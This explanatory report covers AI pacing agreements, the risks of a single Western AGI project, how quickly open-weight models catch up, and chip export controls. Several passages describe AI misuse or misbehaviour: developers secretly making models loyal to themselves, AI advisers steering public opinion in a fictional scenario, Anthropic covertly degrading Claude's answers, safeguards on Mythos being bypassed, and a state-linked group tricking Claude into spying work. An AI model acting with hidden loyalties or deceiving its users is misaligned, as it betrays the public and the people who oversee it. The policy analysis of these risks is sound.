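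In September 2026, four consumers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (also called xAI), alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one.

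Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The regulations could keep out new competitors while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the exemption request "a ruse". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, thought the company didn't need a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. He may well be right about discussions, but a promise to delay a product is much harder to defend in court.

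Whether pacing would protect the leaders depends on which developers it slows. A post defending Anthropic's position, archived by The Code, says the company would prefer to slow only the very best models and leave alone developers who are catching up. The leaders would then lose part of their advantage. If every developer had to pay for the same tests and auditors, the rules would favour the companies that could most easily afford them.

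Section 1 applies only to agreements, so three rivals that agreed to slow down might break it, but a single merged project could slow down legally once the competition authorities or Congress had approved the merger. To avoid this odd result, Felstead suggests that Congress require every developer to stop when its models reach certain capabilities. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, and the law would also bind developers who would never have joined a voluntary agreement. He thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon.

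### Would a single project race less?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson considers how merging Western countries' projects would affect competition, security and power. They expect less racing between Western developers, though perhaps not much less. Teams inside a project can race one another, and governments could regulate separate companies instead of merging them. Competition can improve safety, because companies examine their rivals' models for faults and publish safety research to look responsible.

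A single project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooling the chips of several developers might enlarge the lead, which would give the project more time to be careful later. But China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. The American project might also become slow and bureaucratic. Even if the lead grew, politicians who had created the project to beat China would find it hard to explain why the project should stop.

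A lead is useful for safety only if the people in charge are willing to give some of it up, and a government that creates a single project because it is afraid of losing may not be willing. This is a problem for anyone who supports a single project on the grounds that it would have time to wait.

Forethought is also unsure whether a single project would make model theft less likely. One project would have fewer security systems to attack and more money to protect them, but it would be a more tempting target, and a very large project would still have many employees and buildings to secure. The US government could also protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to keep models from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

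### How few people might be enough

Forethought objects to a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. Large undertakings have always needed many people, and those people can refuse to help. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million, according to 80,000 Hours. If a ruler or an executive could use AI instead, they might need almost no one's cooperation.

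Suppose an illegal plan needs the help of 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. Someone almost certainly will. If the plan needs only ten people, the chance of exposure falls to about 10%. If AI does all the work, there may be nobody left to object.

This assumes that the AI obeys whoever controls it. A developer could train a model to refuse illegal orders, and that model might be less likely to comply than a frightened official. Making AI more obedient would therefore reduce the danger of accidents but could increase the danger of abuse, unless developers also decided when it should disobey.

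The most direct route to extreme power is a coup, which Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar examined in a 2025 paper. 80,000 Hours describes three ways a country with automated armed forces might become vulnerable: its military AI might obey a particular leader instead of the law, a developer might secretly make its models loyal to itself, or someone with much better AI might gain control of others' military systems. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but that record may not hold for automated armed forces because these countries have always had human soldiers.

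A group that outgrew the rest of the economy or supplied most of the government's revenue could also be rich enough to buy political influence, and so would not need a coup.

People might also lose the ability to understand what was happening. In the fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours in which a council runs all American AI development, the president tries to stop a merger that would give one company 60% of the country's AI computing power. Economic models produced by the council's AI predict disaster if he succeeds, and ordinary people's AI advisers tell them that the merger is in the national interest. He gives up, and the company has decided the outcome without breaking into anything or threatening anyone.

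80,000 Hours reports that experts disagree about which of these routes is the most dangerous, and any of them could make the others easier. A single project would make several of them easier. No other developer would have AI good enough to examine the project's models for hidden loyalties. The project would have no commercial reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have worse ones. It would probably also work closely with the government, which would remove an independent centre of power.

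Having rival developers would not fully protect against abuse of power. If one of three companies supplied all the army's AI, a plotter might need to control only that company. The other two could still help discover the plot or warn the public, provided they had access to the army's systems or could see what those systems were doing.

Forethought concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because of the danger of a coup and permanent dictatorship, but says that it is very unsure. It puts the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control at less than 10%, though it acknowledges that many others put it higher. This estimate matters because a merger could be the safer choice if the risk of losing control is high. Suppose a merger raises the chance of a permanent seizure of power from 2% to 6%. If it also reduces the chance of losing control of AI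 from 10% to 8%, the total danger rises from about 12% to 14%. If it instead reduces the chance of losing control from 30% to 20%, the total falls from about 32% to 26%.

But expecting AI to escape control is not enough reason to favour a merger, because a merger might not reduce that danger if it made China race harder. Racing can also make coups more likely, since a hurried developer has less time to check its models for hidden loyalties.

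### Dividing control inside one project

A government could try to get the benefits of a single project without giving it so much power. Forethought suggests limiting the project to pre-training models and testing their safety. It would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. The government could also bar the project from lobbying politicians, buying advertising or investing in the media, and require it to publish its capabilities and risk analyses.

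These rules would reduce the project's influence as long as everyone obeyed them. A company with competitors loses business if it stops selling good models, but a monopoly would share its models only because the rules required it. Forethought has not found a convincing answer to what would stop a project from ignoring the rules once it had become powerful enough.

Outside auditors have a similar weakness. They need the skill to examine the project's models, and most people with that skill might work for the project. They also need someone who will act on their findings. Amodei's November proposals partly answer Karpf, because they would legally require embedded evaluators and let a regulator ban the release of a dangerous model. But if the government runs the project, its own regulator might be reluctant to stop it, so courts, opposition politicians or allied governments would also need access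 to the evaluators' findings.

The auditors must also be independent. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and will pay it $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with that much to lose may hesitate to criticise its client. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the evaluators itself and paying them from a fee on all developers.

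Sharing a project between countries would, at least in theory, make it harder for one leader to take over. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a work in progress, explores how governments might develop AGI together. Votes on a board would not be enough to prevent a takeover if one country hosted all the data centres and could seize them.

Allies would have more influence if they controlled something the project needed. The Netherlands, for example, could stop supplying lithography machines if the United States broke the agreement. That threat would be effective while the project needed new chips every year, but much less so once it had built an AI capable of seizing power, since the chips it already owned would keep running. Partners who wanted real control would therefore have to place some of the project's data centres in their own countries before then.

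## How quickly rivals reproduce a frontier model

A lead can support a monopoly or give a developer time for extra safety work only until rivals catch up. That takes months rather than years, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), in which Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues against governments dropping safety rules to win an AI race.

His main evidence is how quickly Chinese models gained on American ones during 2024. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 within a year. Abiri attributes this to training getting cheaper, researchers publishing their methods and changing jobs, and many developers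 releasing their weights. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, mention a similar claim, in an internal Google memo leaked in 2023, that the leading developers had "no moat".

These scores exaggerate how far the Chinese models had caught up. The best models now get nearly everything on MMLU right, so the gap between their scores had to shrink even if the leader was improving as fast as before. The capability lag, or the time a follower needs to match what the leader could already do, is a better measure.

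### What followers can copy

Rivals can learn what worked from a published paper. Sometimes an announcement is enough, as Davidson thought it was for OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. Several developers followed o1 within months, in some cases using several times less computation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, although the team had little public information to work from.

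Papers rarely include the training data or all the failed experiments, so a follower still has to run its own experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers, use much more computation for experiments than for final training runs. If the final run takes three months, a follower that understood the leader's method perfectly on the day of release would still be three months behind.

Rivals can also discover a method independently. Better security can't prevent this, because nothing passes from the leader to the follower, but the follower has to pay for all the research itself. A shortage of chips can encourage inventiveness, and DeepSeek has found several ways to save computation. But testing ideas takes chips, and Epoch AI notes that many of the most important inventions behind today's models came from companies with plenty of chips, such as Google and OpenAI.

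Researchers who change jobs take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which promising ideas failed. Abiri points out that trade secret law can stop them from disclosing specific secrets, but not from using their general skill and experience. But they leave behind chips, data and their old colleagues. Hiring also helps the leading labs, which can pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

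Distillation copies some of a model's behaviour but not its weights. How much the follower's model, the student, learns depends partly on its size. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on the answers of its reasoning model R1, and Epoch AI gives their results on a mathematics contest and a graduate-level science test:

| Model | Parameters used at a time | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
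| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The large student model kept most of R1's ability. The smallest scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing on the science test.

Distillation needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware.

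A distilled model may do well on the kinds of questions it was trained for and worse elsewhere, especially where it needs broad factual knowledge. Its developer probably also has to do its own reinforcement learning before the model reasons well on a wide range of tasks. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower get close to the frontier with several times less computation, but not ten times less. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, credits distillation with shortening the expensive final step from a strong model to a near-frontier one. It attributes much of the rest of China's success to the country's own researchers, chips and training methods.

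A rival can steal the weights of a model even if the leader has never released it. But the thief doesn't get the data, software and staff that produced the model, so the stolen copy soon becomes outdated unless the thief can improve it. Abiri cites two security failures from 2023: Meta's LLaMA model leaked online, and an intruder stole details of AI development from OpenAI. Neither incident exposed the weights of a frontier model.

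Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the same access that stealing them would, and some developers also publish their methods. Leading developers benefit too, because they can study open-weight models and adopt whatever those models' developers did better.

### How much computation a follower saves

Better algorithms also help followers by reducing the computation they need, but estimates of the rate differ widely. Goldstein and Salib cite an Epoch AI estimate that the computation needed halves about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold reduction each year. Abiri's figures imply a similar rate. The cost of matching GPT-3 fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022, or about 3.2-fold a year, though cheaper chips may account for some of the fall. Anson Ho and colleagues estimate a reduction of about sixfold a year, and Aaron Scher estimates 16-fold to 60-fold.

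The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. The threefold estimate is based on how well language models up to 2023 predicted text, so it leaves out most of the later gains from teaching models to reason. The sixfold estimate is based on scores on many tests, which reflect those gains.

Scher's much higher estimate tracks how much less computation developers need to catch up once a model has first reached some level of capability. Later developers know which methods worked, and they may have trained on the leader's answers, which is called distillation. The computation that went into the leader's model doesn't count towards theirs, so distillation looks like an improvement in algorithms. A developer that trains its model to do well on tests will also seem more efficient than it is.

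The choice of estimate matters a great deal to a follower with little computing power. Suppose it can use only a tenth as much computation as the leader used for a particular model. It can match that model once progress has cut the computation needed to a tenth:

| Saving per year | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

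Real followers have done at least as well as the bottom of this table suggests. In figures Epoch AI published in May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the capabilities index, less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch estimates that training Kimi took about an eleventh as much computation as training GPT-5, though it calls its GPT-5 figure speculative.

Efficiency gains alone won't let a follower catch up with the leader. If the leader can use the same gains, it can train a still better model with its larger supply of chips. A tenfold difference in computing power remains tenfold unless the gains help the follower more.

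### Measured lags

At first the lag shrank quickly. Open-weight developers took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, but DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. In most later measurements, the lag was between three and ten months.

The shortest estimates of the lag come from Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests. Epoch AI reported in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were three months behind the frontier on average. The average for the first five months of 2026 was four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags in two narrower areas, cyber capabilities and reasoning about photographs of partly assembled furniture.

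The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates each model's ability θ and each task's difficulty δ from all the results together. The model's chance of solving the task is then:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and one whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance. Researchers can use this scale to compare models that took different tests. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5 did eight months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that an open-weight model from June matched a closed one from the previous December.

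In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short cyber tasks, as well as on simulated attacks on computer networks. The main simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and about as well on the simulated attacks as one released seven months earlier.

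*How far behind are open models*, from the people who run the machine-learning test WeirdML, used results from 17 tests to measure how long open-weight models took to reach a particular score after a closed model first did. The lag was much longer on private tests, whose questions developers can't easily obtain.

There are two more recent estimates. 80,000 Hours compared Chinese and American models across dozens of tests. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days until open-weight models matched the scores of earlier frontier models.

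| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight models, overall | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight models, overall | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Open-weight models, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Open-weight models, private tests | 8–10 months |
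| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight models, cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open-weight models, furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open-weight models, cyber | 6–7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | December 2026 | Chinese models, overall | 6.5 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |

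Some of the variation arises because models improve in jumps. In Epoch's figures from May, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6, between GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.0 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) at 153.5. Kimi was therefore five months behind if measured against Gemini 3 Pro, or eight months behind if measured against GPT-5. The margins of error are larger than either difference in score.

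Sources differ on whether followers are catching up, which the table doesn't show. AISI found that the lag in cyber capabilities had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models* found that the overall lag had been growing since R1's release in January 2025. Epoch AI thinks the lag has stayed fairly steady because the difference in computing power has too. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

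### Why the published lags may be too short

Developers can make a model look better by training it on tasks that resemble well-known tests, or on the test questions themselves. V4 Pro was about two months behind the frontier on the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, but eight months behind on CAISI's tests, some of which were private. CAISI had committed to its overall set of tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

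The results for GLM-5.2 show a similar pattern. It scored 91% on a public science test, the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On CAISI's private programming test, in which models rewrite software in another language, it scored 42%, while Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

Private tests can also be unfair to open-weight models. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run these models through outside companies, whose systems may be badly configured. CAISI avoided this problem by running the models on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores.

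Reports of a rival catching up may also be premature. Amodei said in May 2026 that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on important tests. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) treated the release as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 failed to achieve the most serious kind of software break-in on any of 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models managed it on about 20. So Amodei's estimate of the cyber gap may well have been right, even though K3 did well on other tests.

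The lag also looks shorter than it is because leaders have models they haven't released. Comparisons of models on general sale miss Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, for example. Suppose an open-weight model matches a closed one six months after the closed model's release. If the leader had its model for three months before releasing it, and the follower held its own back for one, the real lag was 6 + 3 − 1 = 8 months.

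Finally, nearly all of these measurements estimate how long ago closed models were as good as the best open-weight models are today. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier, which depends on future chips, staff and research. AISI warns that its own result does not predict whether open-weight developers will soon reproduce the large advance that Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April 2026. 80,000 Hours reported in December that people still expected China to match Mythos within months, so the lag behind that model was already more than seven months.

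### What a few months are worth

The value of a lead depends on how fast AI is improving. The research organisation METR measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete about half the time. Suppose this length doubles every four months and the leader can now handle tasks that take a person 16 hours. A follower four months behind can handle 8-hour tasks, one seven months behind can handle 4.8-hour tasks, and one ten months behind can handle 2.8-hour tasks. In general, the follower's task length is the leader's multiplied by 2^(−lag / doubling time).

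If the doubling time stays the same, the follower stays at the same fraction of the leader's level. After another year, the four-month follower can handle 64 hours and the leader 128. If the doubling time falls to two months, the same four-month lag leaves the follower at a quarter of the leader's level, and if it falls to one month, at a sixteenth. To stay at half, the follower would have to cut its lag to two months and then to one. It couldn't do that if its final training run alone took three months, even if it learned all the leader's methods immediately.

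A slowdown narrows the gap between leader and follower. If the doubling time rises to eight months, a follower four months behind is at 71% of the leader's level.

The ratio matters most when two sides compete directly, for example when one uses AI to attack computer networks and the other uses it to defend them. For many other purposes, a model only has to be good enough. A company that wants AI to handle two-hour tasks gains nothing from a model that can handle 16-hour ones. Similarly, a criminal who needs a certain level of hacking ability only has to wait until open-weight models reach it, however far ahead the frontier is by then. AISI therefore treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

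### Open-weight models as competitors

Until recently, open-weight models were better at passing tests than at doing paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for anything economically valuable. By August 2026, they thought GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and other multi-step tasks that drove most of Anthropic's rapid growth.

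These models are also much cheaper. AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of cyber tasks that both solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, against $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a good home computer, without a data centre, match the frontier within about a year.

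The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in his newsletter, Interconnects, that open-weight developers are in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. He expects open-weight developers to stay closest in programming, where there is plenty of public code to learn from and a computer can check whether an answer works.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models to countries without a frontier developer, as a hedge against losing access to American models, because nobody can recall published weights.

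But the next model may not be open. In April 2026, Epoch AI observed that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases and that Meta had wavered after years of promoting open ones. If the best open-weight developers close their models, everyone who depends on their weights will fall further behind the frontier, even though the developers' own capability lag stays the same.

### Attempts to block copying

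The leaders have the most control over distillation, because copiers need access to their models. They can limit who uses the strongest models and watch for customers who collect answers in bulk. They can also hide a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which is especially useful for training because it contains the steps as well as the answer. Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is now having trouble with hidden reasoning.

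Anthropic went further in 2026 with a policy that let it degrade Claude's answers, without telling users, when they seemed to be training competing models. Many researchers objected to the secrecy, and the company reversed the policy. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, by the computer scientist Andy Konwinski, describes the episode.

Secrecy had an advantage for Anthropic, since a copier who doesn't know the answers are bad will keep training on them. But an honest researcher wouldn't know either, and might publish false results about the model. Konwinski's main objection is that Anthropic assumed it had the right to decide who could do this kind of research. In October, Anthropic announced stronger defences against distillation.

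Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Decoder thinks Kimi K3's poor cyber results support the accusation, but these results are weak evidence because a developer that had simply put less work into cyber capabilities would get similar ones.

Qian heard people in Washington call for stricter measures against distillation and tighter chip controls, so that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. Sequoia Capital expects new enforcement to make large-scale distillation slower and more expensive, but not to stop state-backed copiers. Such measures also wouldn't prevent rivals from using published research or making the same discoveries independently.

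In September, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier. Tom's Hardware estimates that the lag could grow to about nine months if the new obstacles to distillation hold Chinese developers back further.

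## Chips, data centres and access: what rivals cannot copy

A rival that reproduces a frontier model within months still needs chips to run it. Moonshot has made the weights of Kimi K3 public but recommends running the model on at least 64 linked AI chips, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. In late October 2026, a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips cost about $900,000 in mainland China, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Eight such servers, enough for one 64-chip installation, would cost about $7 million.

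### The same model with a tenth of the chips

Suppose developers A and B have identical models, but A has 100,000 chips and B has 10,000. Each uses half its chips to run the model for customers and half to train the next one. Each copy of the model needs ten chips and earns $20,000 a month. Training the next model takes 150,000 chip-months, where a chip-month is one chip working for a month.

| | A | B |
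|---|---|---|
| Copies at work | 5,000 | 500 |
| Monthly income | $100 million | $10 million |
| Time to train the next model | 3 months | 30 months |

If B stopped serving customers and used all its chips for training, it would still need 15 months to train the model. It would earn nothing in that time, and A could train five such models. A can also spend its larger income on more chips. Buying enough chips to catch up would be expensive for B, since Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a 100,000-chip cluster costs $3 billion to $5 billion.

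B does much better if it can copy A's next model as well, because it avoids the 30 months of training. But it can still run only a tenth as many copies as A. How much that matters depends on the task. A criminal looking for one flaw in one program may need only a few copies, and thousands more are little help if the task can't be split up. B is at a much greater disadvantage if it wants to test thousands of research ideas, supply a whole country's businesses or defend all their networks at once.

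A developer with few chips can also publish its model's weights and let others run it. Chinese developers' models had about 66% of the traffic on OpenRouter in July 2026, according to Akimitsu. Woodward and Rogoyski mention a survey of young companies backed by the investor Y Combinator, in which nearly half used open-weight models for most of their AI work, mainly through American providers or on their own hardware. Chinese developers can therefore reach far more users than their own chips could serve, but much of the income probably goes to whoever owns the chips that run the models.

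### Who has the compute

Estimates of each country's share are rough. The Council of Economic Advisers' figure of 74% for the United States comes from a partial count in May 2025. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an April 2026 index by the Center for a New American Security, which gives the United States and China a combined 90% or so of the compute used to develop and run frontier AI. If China has about a sixteenth of America's computing power, as 80,000 Hours estimates, the split is about 85% for the United States, 5% for China and 10% for everyone else, though the Center and 80,000 Hours may not have counted the same chips.

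The shares also depend on whether one counts chips by location, owner or user. If a Chinese company rents American chips in a Malaysian data centre, a count by location adds them to Malaysia's total and understates what Chinese developers can use.

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, propose measuring a country's strength in AI by both its total computing power and its number of frontier models of each generation. They compare models to fighter aircraft, where a small fleet of the newest generation can do well against a larger fleet of much older ones. They also note that a country with plenty of chips may run out of electricity or water for its data centres. According to Akimitsu, a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two in 2008. A rival that cannot match a country's data centres may still be able to damage them,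 as Iran has tried to do with drones.

### Where the supply chain is most concentrated

Akimitsu's index is much higher for the inputs behind AI models than for the models themselves. Other parts of the supply chain fit this pattern, with one company supplying about 86% of AI chips and factories in Taiwan making 92% of the most advanced processors.

Akimitsu's index leaves out small suppliers that appear in the data only as a group, so the published figures are minimums. If two suppliers have 50% and 20% and unnamed ones share the remaining 30%, the index is 2,500 + 400 = 2,900. If a single company held that 30%, it would add another 900. The data also vary in quality. The figures for mineral production come from the US Geological Survey, but the one for models comes from OpenRouter alone.

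Part of the rise occurs because Akimitsu counts companies for models and chips but countries for minerals. Frontier models are also highly concentrated when counted by the developer's country. On that basis they scored 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026, up from 2,977 in 2023. The 2026 score is close to the 6,241 for cobalt refining, although it is based on only 23 models.

Akimitsu argues that a supplier with nearly the whole market poses a greater danger by refusing to sell than by raising its price. If gallium made up 0.1% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would make the chip only 0.1% more expensive. But a manufacturer that could not get any gallium could not make the chip at all. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

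Competition authorities can do little about these suppliers. An American court can block a merger between two cloud companies, but it cannot create a second maker of advanced lithography machines or break up China's refineries. Governments use export controls and subsidies instead.

### How dependence becomes political power

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced this kind of index in 1945, the year he published a book on trade and national power. He argued that a state can turn unequal dependence on trade into political influence. Suppose a small country sells goods worth 20% of its output to a large neighbour, and those goods make up only 0.5% of the neighbour's imports. If the trade stopped, the small country would suffer a severe recession, while the neighbour would hardly notice. The neighbour can therefore demand concessions without stopping the trade. Hirschman thought large states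 might direct trade towards smaller partners to put themselves in this position.

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman updated the idea in 2019 for networks such as the one banks use to send payment messages. A state that controls the centre of a network can cut others off or watch what passes through it. Woodward and Rogoyski apply this to AI, where a few companies and their data centres serve customers worldwide.

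The United Arab Emirates has invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024. In return for an agreement with the United States on an enormous data centre campus, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Other countries' national AI projects also leave them dependent on foreign partners. About 70% of these projects have one, and four fifths of those partners are American.

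American companies depend on foreign customers too, and Woodward and Rogoyski think this makes extreme restrictions commercially unattractive. But their foreign income comes from many countries, so cutting off any one of them would harm an American developer much less than it would harm that country.

### Export controls and China's chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, and in January the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Nvidia could ship China at most half as many H200s as it shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling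 AI chips to China despite US approval*, and the two newer generations, Blackwell and Rubin, remained banned.

The Chinese government then held up the imports itself. In early November, CNA reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China. By comparison, xAI's Colossus 2 data centre has about 550,000 newer chips. Several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 H200s each. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China but gave no reason (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). In the previous quarter, it had sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products there, about 2% of its revenue.

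Chinese companies had also been renting chips they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers. The Commerce Department's new rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 H200s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

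A Chinese company might stay under the limit at each of many separate data centres. This would help more with serving customers than with a large training run, which needs closely connected chips, because the rule counts linked data centres together. The rule could still affect many chips. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that it might reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia replied that it had enough other customers waiting. If so, many of the chips that Chinese companies lose will go to their competitors.

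Prices suggest that the shortage in China is real. The price of an H200 server there roughly tripled in the year to October 2026, and sellers were asking more than three times as much for one with the newer Blackwell chips. But China's own import restrictions also push prices up, so American controls are only part of the explanation.

Chinese chips do not yet match the H200, according to CNA. It cites a July report that officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training but wanted them to run their models on Chinese processors. The officials apparently thought Chinese chips were good enough for running models but less suitable for training them. Meituan has trained a model entirely on Chinese chips, so it is possible, though perhaps at a higher cost.

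The main evidence against the controls is that Chinese developers have stayed only months behind with a small fraction of America's computing power. The controls have clearly limited how many chips Chinese companies can use, but there is much less evidence that they have held back the best Chinese models. The controls may also help Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, made this argument while lobbying for permission to sell to China. He had an obvious commercial interest, but China's refusal to admit hundreds of thousands of H200s partly supports him. The Chinese government seems willing to accept a shortage now to build up its own chip industry.

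### Refusing access to a model

A developer can also keep its best model to itself or choose who may use it, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would limit access to the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers.

Cutting off access to a model takes effect much faster than refusing to sell chips. A chip that a customer already owns keeps working after an export ban, but a developer can immediately block users of a model it runs in its own data centres. It can also restore access for some customers and not others.

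The US government used this power on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Mythos or Fable to any foreigner, including those living in the United States. Someone had reportedly bypassed the safeguards and exposed the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos, and on 1 July foreign customers got Fable back with stronger safeguards.

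Legal commentators cited by Woodward and Rogoyski called this the first use of export controls against access to a running model. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. The November rule repealed a separate, never-enforced control on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. But the June order relied on older powers that remain in force, so the government could issue another.

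Woodward and Rogoyski worry that countries could lose access to frontier models for defence while attackers can still use models that are nearly as good. Attackers can remove the safeguards from open-weight models or use closed ones under false pretences. In 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state tricked Claude into doing an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The group claimed to be testing the organisations' defences. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and nobody outside Anthropic has verified the account.

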